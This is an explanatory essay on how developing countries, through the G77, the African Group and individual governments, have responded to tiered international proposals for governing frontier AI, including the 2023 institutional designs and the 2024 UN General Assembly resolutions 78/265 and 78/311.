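# How developing countries have responded to tiered proposals for governing frontier AI

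## What a tiered proposal is, and who speaks for developing countries

Tiered proposals for governing frontier AI are plans for international rules in which every state has some voice, but only some states make decisions, have duties or send inspectors. Researchers have published such plans since 2023, and governments have built looser versions around summits and clubs. Developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership, have responded mainly through UN negotiations, joint declarations and leaders' speeches. Hardly any of these countries use the word "tier". Some have responded directly to a particular proposal, but the views of most can only be inferred from what they say about representation, sovereignty and development, which is weaker evidence.

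### Why designers reach for tiers

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it as general-purpose models capable enough to put public safety at risk. The difference matters to poorer countries because, under the second definition, a model still counts as frontier AI after better ones appear, for as long as it is dangerous and wherever in the world somebody runs it.

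Very few places build such models. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites Stanford University's estimate that private investors put $344.7 billion into AI worldwide in 2025. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion, or 83 per cent, and China for $12.4 billion, though the estimate excludes state money and so understates China's weight. Companies produced over 90 per cent of the year's significant models. Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States has 4,438, and these counts probably understate the gap, since a small server hall counts the same as a campus built to train AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that countries that depend on technology they do not control also have less influence over its rules.

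Suppose a proposed rule bars companies from training very large models without a safety test. It would cover most of the companies that matter if Washington and Beijing both adopted it, but if either stayed out, the signatures of 150 other governments would change little. So the rule's designer offers the indispensable states extra influence. Trager and colleagues say these states may not join without it, though granting it may sacrifice some equity and legitimacy. They list weighted votes, permanent board seats, and consensus decision-making, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. Speed is also a reason to keep the group small, since fewer members can agree faster. Secrecy is another reason, because limiting how many officials see how a leading model works limits how many can copy it.

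A tiered proposal creates a body with two levels. Members of the deciding tier adopt, interpret or enforce the rules. Members of the consultative tier can speak and advise but cannot adopt or block anything. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a very clear deciding tier, an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, with room for other powerful states later. A less clear example is the selective "Track 1" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a plan for the international AI summits. Its sixteen possible members include India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American state.

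Unlike a tiered design, a club such as the G7 group of rich democracies excludes nonmembers altogether. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts 118 of the UN's 193 members that had joined none of seven major AI initiatives. Some clubs also choose members by criteria other than capability. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI defined it by its members' shared democratic values, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). A club can become more like a tiered design by adding an outer group. In 2024 the G7 added a Friends Group to its Hiroshima Process on AI, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as a case of core and expanded membership.

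The case for tiers is strong for training models but much weaker for using them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and Trager and colleagues expect people in many states to obtain dangerous capabilities. That supports what *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) calls perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement, that a regime has to be global to work, as with pandemics or terrorism. This argument is more about effectiveness than fairness.

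### Two designs from 2023

The first design only loosely fits its common description as a nuclear inspectorate for AI. The comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four bodies. A commission of experts would assess risks and opportunities, like the UN's climate panel. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or develop advanced systems for societies that lack them, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. A safety project would pool researchers and computing power. The IAEA comparison applies chiefly to the governance organisation's most intrusive work, in which inspectors might one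 day look for large data centres and enter them. Ho and colleagues call this only "partly analogous" to nuclear safeguards. The analogy persists in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which includes an agency with much the same mix of standards, inspections and shared access.

Trager and colleagues went another way. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models, and it would work roughly like this:

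1. The organisation sets minimum standards. A state might, for example, have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation checks both the law and the state's capacity to enforce it, then grants or withholds a certificate.
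4. Certified states refuse imports of goods with AI from uncertified places anywhere in their supply chains. They may also refuse to sell those places advanced chips.

In the stronger version, a state is certified only if it enacts these trade bans itself, so each new member adds to the pressure on states that haven't joined. The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short.

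Senegal has about seven data centres and no frontier developer. Five questions show what each design would mean for a country like it.

| Question | Ho and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak? | Ideally experts and states from all regions, in the commission | All UN states, while a core group designs the body; later, non-frontier states on the board |
| Who decides? | An open question; frontier states might act first on urgent risks | A board that might reserve places for the states with the most advanced AI industries |
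| Who is bound? | States that adopt the standards, above all those with frontier companies | In effect, any state that wants to trade in AI goods with certified ones |
| Who may inspect? | Perhaps an international body, at large data centres | National regulators; international staff where a state asks for them |
| Who benefits? | Underserved societies, through access to advanced systems | Certified states, through open markets; poorer ones also get cheap monitoring and help |

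Under certification, Senegal would get competent oversight of its companies for much less than a national agency would cost. But it would lose trade unless it followed standards that, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack, might begin with "just a few major players". The United States and China would supervise their own laboratories, while international staff would work mostly in countries without a capable regulator. The full report presents this international oversight as a voluntary service, but it also raises the possibility of making access to exports conditional on accepting monitoring by the organisation or a leading state, which it acknowledges would be controversial.

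The attraction of the Ho design is access to frontier AI, which Ho and colleagues suggest offering as a reward for joining the safety regime. They also consider excluding states likely to misuse it, and they doubt how much access alone would achieve where schooling, infrastructure and local firms are missing.

The nuclear precedent shows how much the five answers can differ. According to Trager and colleagues, the IAEA's statute guarantees board seats to the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, while inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the states without nuclear weapons. The most privileged states on the board are thus partly exempt from the checks. An AI regime could easily produce the opposite result. Senegal, which has almost nothing to inspect, might have no duties and still have no say over models its citizens use every day. A country's exclusion from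 the deciding tier therefore isn't enough to show whether it is worse off. Cai and Guan go further and argue that inclusion rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision". That position also suits any power that would rather provide equipment than share voting power.

### Who speaks for the South

Every institution listed on the two 2023 papers is British, American or Canadian. The governments on the receiving end speak through several overlapping groups.

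The largest group speaking for developing countries is the G77 and China. Seventy-seven developing countries founded it in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. China does not count itself as a member but joins in the group's positions. This is awkward on frontier AI, because the group is the main representative of countries likely to be placed in a consultative tier, while China is one of the two states that would sit in almost any deciding tier. The chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay held it in 2026.

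The G77 works by consensus. The chair's diplomats circulate a draft, members propose changes, and the text goes forward once nobody objects. Phrases that even a handful of governments dislike are removed or softened, so the final text tends to state general principles. When the group's foreign ministers met on 25 September 2026, their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) opened by reaffirming the UN Charter, the equality of states and non-interference. A government speaking for itself commits nobody else and can say much more. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Pakistan sided that month with those who want frontier AI developed more slowly, but added the condition that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is not in the G77, asked for a UN convention on AI. Silence in a group text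 is also poor evidence of consent, because the members may have disagreed.

The African Group is the 54 African members of the UN negotiating together, in New York, Geneva and elsewhere. The African Union is an organisation with its own summits, staff and continental AI strategy. Its 55 members are the same 54 states plus the Sahrawi Republic, which is not a UN member. The African Group produces amendments to UN drafts, while the African Union produces policy for Africa. Small island states have their own alliance at the UN and regional bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. Cai and Guan think these bodies help small states to be heard, as far as their limited staff and expertise allow.

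Another group is the large or rich countries with AI ambitions of their own. India has approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion and deployed more than 38,000 AI processors. Brazil has a plan worth about 23 billion reais, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has launched an AI company, HUMAIN. Governments like these can speak for the South while hoping to join the upper tier themselves. India is already on the list for Track 1, and a country in that position may care more about getting into the upper tier than about abolishing it.

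Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, have tried to bring order to this variety. They sort countries by capability (computing infrastructure, research, capital, skills, regulatory capacity) and by what each government wants AI policy to do. Four types result:

- Development-first states, among them Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and most of the African Union, treat AI policy as part of development policy and resist narrowing it to the safety of frontier models.
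- Rule-balancing states, chiefly the Southeast Asian members of ASEAN, use voluntary regional guidelines to keep some distance from American, European and Chinese rules.
- Sovereignty-shaping states, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have the markets or money to push rules of their own.
- External-embedding states, mostly Pacific and Caribbean islands and some small Latin American economies, largely adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies.

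The scheme helps counter the habit of treating the South as one bloc, and Cai and Guan are open about its limits. It covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, rests partly on estimates, and describes the position around 2025. It has no "high" capability tier because, in their view, virtually no Southern country comes near the United States or China. They don't assign China a type, but treat it as one of the outside powers whose rules others must adapt to.

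The boundaries between the types are also rough. Cai and Guan see a pronounced gap in government readiness for AI between the two stronger types and the two weaker ones, yet in their table Kenya (68th in the world) and Nigeria (70th) rank above Mexico (77th), which they class as sovereignty-shaping. Uruguay, in the weakest type, ranks 55th, ahead of South Africa, and in 2026 it spoke for the whole G77. The typology classifies domestic policy, so it doesn't show what a government will say in a negotiation about who decides.

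### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Developing countries have made much of their response through resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly can make recommendations and run the UN's own affairs, which includes setting up bodies, writing their terms of reference, approving the UN budget and asking the Secretary-General for reports. In August 2025 it used those powers to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. It cannot oblige a state to license a model or a company to open a data centre. That would take a national law or a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Cai and Guan call the resolutions "hortatory" and point out that developing countries are strongest in the forums with the most legitimacy and the least binding force, and have least influence in the technical standards bodies and export-control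 arrangements that shape what people can build or buy.

Important questions in the General Assembly need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which is 129 votes if all 193 take part. If the G77 held together, it could pass any resolution on AI over the objections of every state that hosts a frontier company, but those states could then ignore the resolution.

This makes adoption "without a vote" appealing. The president of the Assembly asks whether members wish to adopt the draft and, if no one objects, declares it adopted. Governments that did not fully support the text may still have accepted it because they didn't dislike it enough to demand a vote. To avoid objections, sponsors soften the draft beforehand. Because there is no tally, governments' reservations appear only in the statements their diplomats make around the adoption, where a government may dissociate itself from a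 particular paragraph.

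## The arguments for and against a consultative seat

States in the lower tier of a tiered design would be subject to rules with real force but have no vote on them, nearly the reverse of a General Assembly resolution, which they can vote on but which has little force. The complaint that this gives them voice without power rests on three claims. The first is that rules made by the leading AI states and companies reach everyone else through markets, chips and access to models. The second is that a consultative seat gives a government no means of amending or blocking those rules. The third is that governments that take the seat lend legitimacy to an order that favours the leaders. Most of the scholars and campaigners who argue this way concentrate on one or two of these claims, usually about AI governance in general, so the full argument is a composite.

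### The charge

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) make the fullest case that rules set by AI leaders spread to other countries. They argue that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set standards by building what everyone else ends up using, even where it fits local needs badly. They also point to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to become the norm abroad, and describe draft laws in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico that grade AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does.

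The plainest case is US chip policy, on which no African government had a vote. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips. According to Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025), the rule favoured the North and left Africa in a second tier with limited access. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept other chip controls, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* by Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore.

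This first claim is empirical and, for chips, hardly in doubt. If the United States refuses an export licence, the chips don't reach Ghana. The evidence on laws is weaker, because a parliament may copy a foreign statute by choice. ASEAN borrowed the idea of grading risk for its voluntary guide but used its own three grades, which looks more like choice than compulsion. To show compulsion, one would need cases where a government argued against a foreign rule but then adopted it to keep its market access or supplies. The Brussels effect also depends on the size of Europe's market, not on European laboratories, so a deciding tier made up only of states with frontier companies would leave out a major source of the rules.

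A consultative seat carries no vote, but researchers can test whether decision-makers take the advice. Okolo and Raji reject any inclusion that means attending "on the sidelines" or signing agreements that others have already drafted. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that summits have put poorer countries' themes on their agendas, but that this has not led to influence over decisions. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, calls the participation of Southern civil society in formal AI governance largely symbolic. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writing group is Chinese, makes the most direct claim about states, that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly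 any effect on decisions.

These are informed judgements, but much of the evidence comes from summits, which are not standing bodies with an advisory chamber. Comparing the drafts and final texts of such bodies would provide better evidence. The claim that advisers have little influence holds if their amendments almost never survive into the final text, and fails if a fair share survive against the deciders' initial wishes.

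The legitimacy argument has the longest academic history. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include more Southern participants without shifting resources, agenda-setting or decisions, then use the numbers as publicity. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses a harsher term, "participation-washing", for inviting people without giving them any real power to decide. It is mainly concerned with communities, however, and accepts that high-stakes fields may need some limits on participation. *Global AI Governance* (2025) warns that participation without practical safeguards becomes merely symbolic. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, makes an equal voice for the South a condition of any legitimate discussion. CADE's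 *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that Southern civil society groups issued a joint statement the same month objecting to concentrated decision-making.

International tax is a good test of whether giving countries a seat wins their consent. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, long wrote the rules for taxing multinationals, then opened its talks to more than 140 jurisdictions through the Inclusive Framework. In 2021, 136 of them agreed on a reform. Yet many lower-income countries complained about how little influence they had had, as Hearson reported in *Imposing Standards*. The G77 soon proposed a tax body under the UN instead, and two years later Nigeria tabled a General Assembly resolution on a UN tax convention. According to Christensen (2024), in *Between revolution and rhetoric*, it passed by 125 votes to 48, with most of the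 opposition coming from OECD members and other developed states.

Membership didn't stop countries from objecting, which counts against the strong claim that it silences them. A weaker version still stands, since the OECD could present its reform as the work of 136 jurisdictions despite the objections.

### An illustration: one rule, two effects

In a hypothetical governing body, an assembly of 190 states, including Senegal, advises a board of twelve. The board proposes that anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must hold a licence, and that companies may export advanced chips only to countries with a regulator the board has approved.

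1. The board circulates its draft for sixty days. Senegal and 140 other states ask it to exempt orders of fewer than 2,000 chips for universities and hospitals.
2. The board thanks the assembly and adopts the draft unchanged, by nine votes to three.
3. Nobody in Senegal trains models of that size, so the licence requirement affects no one there.
4. A university in Dakar orders 1,500 chips to train a model in Wolof. The supplier refuses, because the board has not approved a Senegalese regulator.
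5. The university rents computing time abroad, at a higher price and under another country's law.

All countries may speak, but only the board's twelve members decide. The rule formally binds only the companies that train the largest models and those that export chips, but it constrains the university in Dakar just as firmly. Regulators in the member states inspect the developers, and Senegal has no right to see their findings. If licensing prevents a disaster, Senegal benefits along with everyone else and pays nothing directly. The board's members get the same protection and also keep their lead in chips.

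The licence requirement imposes no duties on Senegal and gives it some protection, so a consultative seat may be acceptable for licensing decisions, although Senegal might want a stricter threshold and couldn't insist on one. The chip restriction, however, is effectively a duty, so the complaint that a consultative seat gives Senegal a voice but no power applies fully to it.

If the assembly could veto the board's rules by a two-thirds vote (127 states), Senegal would probably get its exemption. The chips might still not arrive, because the exporting state could keep the same restriction under its own law.

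### The replies

Defenders of tiers can argue that duties should fall on those who create the risk, a principle few Southern authors dispute. The World Internet Conference wants leading developers to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, while affected parties keep a right to supervise. The precedent comes from climate law. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) describe how developing countries won "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. India strongly defended this principle at the 2015 Paris talks. The resulting agreement calls on developed countries to lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts and only encourages other countries to move towards such cuts.

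This is a moral argument, so evidence won't settle it, and it covers only who is bound. Under the climate convention, poorer countries have lighter duties but are full parties with an equal formal say. Anyone who cites climate law to support a consultative tier has to explain why AI governance should keep the lighter duties but drop the equal say. The World Internet Conference suggests a middle option, a hearing at which states, before a major decision took effect, would jointly review how it was made.

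A more practical reply is that exemption is worth having, because binding rules can harm developing countries, as the history of drug patents shows. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement required members to protect patents in all fields of technology for at least twenty years. Developing countries had to change their laws to comply, at a time when HIV was spreading through countries such as South Africa and Brazil. Members did not adopt the Doha Declaration until 2001, after African states and their allies had pressed the issue. The declaration supported flexibilities such as compulsory licensing, where a government lets somebody make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

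But an exempt country can also become a dumping ground for risky AI work. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young campaigners mostly from the South, recalls how companies shipped toxic waste to countries with weak environmental laws before the Basel Convention. Abungu and colleagues see a related danger in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. Developers in India or Singapore might fine-tune an openly released model until it is as capable and risky as frontier models. Abungu and colleagues therefore propose lighter duties instead of none: developers would report risk assessments to a government agency and need official approval before release where the risk looks severe. They admit that many fine-tuned chatbots of 2023 copied a stronger model's style but lacked its knowledge, so the danger is more predicted than observed.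 The exemption would be more harmful than it seems if companies moved risky training or releases to exempt states.

The evidence that clubs act faster is mixed. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* describes clubs as accepting fewer members in return for cohesion. Some clubs have moved quickly. Within two years of the first AI safety summit in 2023, governments on several continents had set up safety institutes. By then, though, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had dropped "safety" from its title.

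Large membership may not be what slows a forum down. Chesterman's account of talks on autonomous weapons suggests another cause. States have discussed these weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, with little progress, and Chesterman observes that the states more capable of deploying them tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A twelve-member AI board would consist largely of the states with the most to lose from restrictions. Chesterman's example of swift action is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a treaty open to every state. A fair comparison would measure how long similar rules take to go from proposal to enforcement in small and large bodies.

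Png cites research on Southern states as a neglected source of global norms. Abungu and colleagues add that non-aligned states pressed for a fairer review process under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the G77 secured consensus decision-making at the UN's trade and development conference. But these states were full members, not advisers, and could withhold their agreement, so the examples don't show that advice alone can shape the agenda.

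The tax talks are a closer precedent for a consultative seat. Hearson and his coauthors studied attendance data and interviewed dozens of participants in the Inclusive Framework. They found that individuals from lower-income countries who had the right expertise and connections won "narrow yet significant successes". This is evidence that countries in a weak position can have some influence, but these countries were again members of the body.

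Writers from the Global South also disagree about how weak a role is worth accepting. Podar and colleagues suggest that summit hosts ask absent governments afterwards for comments on what the summit resolved and ideas for the next agenda. Okolo and Raji want regional working groups with real decision-making power, and would probably see consultation after the event as part of the problem.

Critics of a consultative seat find it hardest to answer the argument that a vote is worth little to countries that depend on others for computing power. The World Internet Conference reports that countries of the North hold 75 per cent of the most powerful supercomputers and Africa less than 1 per cent. Relative to local incomes, AI processors cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in developed countries. *Global AI Governance* argues that this gap already prevents Southern states from participating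 meaningfully, and proposes starting with public pools of computing power.

Tax is a less encouraging precedent for AI because a UN majority on tax can build on each government's power to tax sales within its borders, whatever other states think, whereas a majority vote cannot produce chips. However, Chesterman argues that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. If so, a place on the board also gives a country less influence than it appears to.

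Some countries have another kind of bargaining power. Abungu and colleagues point to data centres that developers may need, workers whose ratings help train models, and India's 18 publicly built supercomputers. A government that hosts something the companies depend on could set conditions without a seat. Senegal has much less to bargain with, so it gains more than India from any formal rights a body grants.

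### Whether a regulator can use its seat

A government may also be unable to make much use of a seat. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with the companies that supply frontier models, and may end up leaving their lawmaking to foreign consultants or corporations. All three work at AI Safety Asia, a nongovernmental organisation. They present this as a problem for every country, because harms may go undetected in a country whose regulator cannot evaluate a frontier model, and then spread.

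In the invented assembly, the board might tell Senegal's delegate that a certain model is safe, or that 10^26 operations is the right threshold. With nobody at home to check either claim, the delegate could only support it or object in general terms, even with a vote. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reports a similar complaint, that many countries use imported AI with no local capacity to audit it. The submission asks for regional audit units and for companies to disclose failure rates by language and gender. Both would help countries too small to staff their own laboratory.

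Lack of expertise is only part of the difficulty, because even a very good evaluator in Dakar would need access to the model. In mid-2026 the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking classified. Many useful interventions, however, need no evaluator. Senegal, for example, already knew that its university wanted chips.

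Making competence a condition of entry also carries a political risk, because the leading states can decide what counts as competence. This is close to the gatekeeping Pakistan warned of in September 2026. Bąk and colleagues avoid this by asking for capacity and an equal seat together. They propose a permanent UN workstream on catastrophic risk, with members balanced by region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Governments could then share expertise that few could afford alone. Researchers could test whether this would give them more influence by comparing how many amendments states with and without such expertise get adopted in the same body. The tax study suggests a modest effect.

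### What the UN's legitimacy is worth

In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke (2026) defends the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that so far decides very little. Before joining the American think tank, Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that many of the governments that pushed for the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because only the UN lets every country take part.

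Oweke would use that legitimacy by taking AI to the UN early, before developing countries come to depend on technology and rules they did not help to make. These countries have spent years trying to correct other arrangements made without them, through efforts such as the UN tax convention and a new platform for indebted countries, which is meant to counter a system run largely by creditors. Both efforts have been slow and painful.

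Oweke also thinks consultation could lead to decisions. Summaries of the dialogue's meetings will feed into talks among governments, and those talks will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, expected between October 2027 and August 2028. The review could give the dialogue a negotiated outcome, begin work on a legal instrument, or close the UN's AI bodies. If the UN fails, Oweke expects exclusive clubs to keep setting rules while national policies diverge. In that case, he expects the United States, China and the EU to compete to export their models, and India, Brazil and Indonesia to seek influence of their own.

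His argument depends on whether the leading states and companies want the UN's approval enough to make concessions for it. Podar and colleagues believe that they should, since governments may dismiss an agreement made without the South as neo-colonial and then ignore it. But their own example, the UN's migration compact, fits their argument poorly, because governments that had helped to negotiate it still withdrew. Chesterman is more sceptical about the UN's influence, recalling that in 2024 its members had little appetite for an ambitious AI institution and even less money for one. Evidence of such influence would be a leading state or company accepting a limit it would otherwise have refused, in order to gain the support of governments in the lower tier. Developing countries could then win larger concessions by threatening to leave their consultative seat empty.

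## From the first complaints to the two General Assembly resolutions, 2023 to July 2024

Developing countries told the UN what they wanted from AI before anyone had offered them a consultative seat. On 25 May 2023, some weeks before the first of the two 2023 designs appeared, a third secretary at Cuba's UN mission spoke for the G77 and China at consultations on the planned Global Digital Compact. The group's main complaint, in its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), was that poorer countries needed digital tools to develop but could not get them on equal terms. It said these countries were still paying to recover from COVID-19, and it cited a UN report estimating that AI could contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

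The group asked for help with building skills. It also suggested an international technology framework that could give developing countries preferential access to advanced technology and end "discriminatory restrictions", which it did not define. Cuba, under an American embargo since the 1960s, had its own reasons to dislike restrictions, but the phrase would also suit any country that feared losing its supply of chips or software.

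The group was cautious about rule-making. It said the Compact could "explore the possibility" of norms and regulatory standards for using AI in sustainable development, "with the effective participation of developing countries". It did not discuss catastrophic risk or mention any of the clubs then working on AI. The group clearly wanted to help write rules on AI for development, but this evidence does not show whether it also wanted to help write rules for the most capable models.

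The group's leaders met in Havana that September and adopted a declaration on science, technology and innovation. The declaration contains thirteen references to "digital" matters and none to artificial intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*. Digital Watch could not tell whether the leaders left AI out because they feared it would draw attention away from the digital divide. Unfamiliarity with the subject is an unlikely reason, because the group had taken a position on AI four months earlier.

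The leaders were clearer on digital governance in general. They wanted governments to lead and other stakeholders to take an active part, and they tied digital policy to UN agreements, including the coming Compact. They also supported open-source models. A regime in which a few companies and their home governments set the rules would fit badly with these positions, though the leaders were not responding to any such proposal.

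### Who went to Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI safety summit, which focused on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that 28 countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. China signed, as did eleven members of the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. That was fewer than one in ten of the group. Three of Africa's 54 states signed, and none in the Caribbean or the Pacific islands did.

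The signatories agreed on an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks" from AI. Eleven G77 governments thus accepted that frontier AI posed a safety problem they should help solve, which counts against the idea that the Global South cares only about development. But a joint declaration is weak evidence of what each government would have asked for alone.

Bletchley was also a poor test of how these governments would react to being placed in a lower tier, because the summit had no rules for them to vote on. Britain chose the guests, and the main division was between the 28 countries that attended and the 165 other UN members. Dawn reported that London had scaled back ideas such as a new regulatory body after sensing little enthusiasm for them. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology minister, said the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation".

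### The American resolution

The United States then took the subject to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. An administration official quoted in Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) traced the draft resolution to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in July 2023. Those commitments fed into the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct that October, and then into the Bletchley declaration.

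This looks very like the route that critics of consultative seats describe, in which companies and leading states settle the rules and everyone else receives them. Here, though, everyone else could bargain over the text before it became final. When Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, introduced it on 21 March 2024, she said that it built on the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership on AI and the principles of the G20 and the OECD (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024). Yet none of those names appears in resolution 78/265 itself (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). It cites only UN work, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the World Summit on the Information Society. A government could therefore support the resolution without endorsing groups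 that had never admitted it.

The talks took about three months. According to Medicine Hat News, a Canadian newspaper, a senior US official said that negotiators had spent 42 hours in joint sessions and hundreds more with individual countries, and had accepted input from 120 nations. In Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution to Safely Develop AI*, an official also described "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and other adversaries, and said that the Americans had accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba proposed. All these details come from the main sponsor, which had an interest in making the process sound inclusive, but China's decision to co-sponsor the resolution suggests that the concessions were real.

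The negotiators went through several drafts in private, and the Assembly adopted the one the sponsors had submitted on 11 March. Comparing this text with the G77's requests of May 2023 helps show what developing countries gained or lost.

Developing countries gained most on capacity-building. In paragraph 4 of the resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the Assembly called on states to assist them with digital infrastructure, research, technical expertise, financing and the use of data and computing power. UN drafters normally treat "calls upon" as firmer than "encourages", the verb that introduces most of the resolution's safety measures. However, the resolution specifies no sum of money or deadline and creates no fund.

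The final text dropped preferential access and referred instead to the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of the technology refuse. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States took these words "to mean a voluntary basis". In place of the demand to end discriminatory restrictions, the Assembly recognised in paragraph 9 only a need for more collaboration to promote a "non-discriminatory" business environment. The final text was far from the group's opening position, although comparing the two does not reveal which government asked for which words.

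On safety, the Assembly encouraged governments to promote seventeen kinds of measure, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. They include:

- testing systems for risks before anyone deploys them;
- letting users and outsiders report flaws and incidents;
- protecting systems physically and against intruders;
- labelling AI-generated content where that is technically feasible;
- keeping people in a position to review automated decisions.

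In a separate, stricter paragraph, the Assembly called on all states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law. It did not say who should judge which systems those are.

The resolution has little to do with frontier AI specifically. It does not use the term or set a threshold of computing power, and it mentions "advanced" systems only in a clause about sharing information on risks. The risks it lists include discrimination, false information, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", but not a loss of human control. Thomas-Greenfield spoke of "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes, biased algorithms and job disruption.

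It also covers only non-military AI. If a hospital and a defence ministry run the same model, the recommendations apply only to the hospital's use. This limit made agreement easier because no state had to discuss its own weapons, but it left out some of the uses that a treaty on dangerous models would most need to address. Thomas-Greenfield hoped the talks would serve as an example for later ones on the military use of AI.

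Fifty-five states sponsored the draft of 11 March, including the United States, Brazil, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, South Africa and Zambia. Three days later, the United States and 54 co-sponsors urged other governments to join them. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published their appeal on its website as the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Chile, India and Kenya joined the statement, but Brazil and South Africa did not, although they had sponsored the draft. The statement listed poverty, health, food security, climate, energy and education as the challenges that safe AI should help to meet.

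The resolution had 123 sponsors by the day it was adopted. Those that joined late included China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Senegal. The sponsors included 22 of Africa's 54 states and every G77 member that had signed at Bletchley except Rwanda. This support came after the United States, the main sponsor, had settled the subject and the first draft. Developing countries had used their votes, or the threat of them, to amend the American proposal.

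### The Chinese resolution

China tabled its own draft on 25 June 2024. The Assembly adopted it six days later, also without a vote and without changes, as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building. He said China had acted because the gap in AI technology between North and South was widening.

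The July resolution describes assistance in more detail than the March one. The Assembly encouraged developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", to offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. China clearly belongs to the second group, so it could present itself as both a developing country and a donor. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity. He had to produce this report "within existing resources", and it was the only new product that either resolution required.

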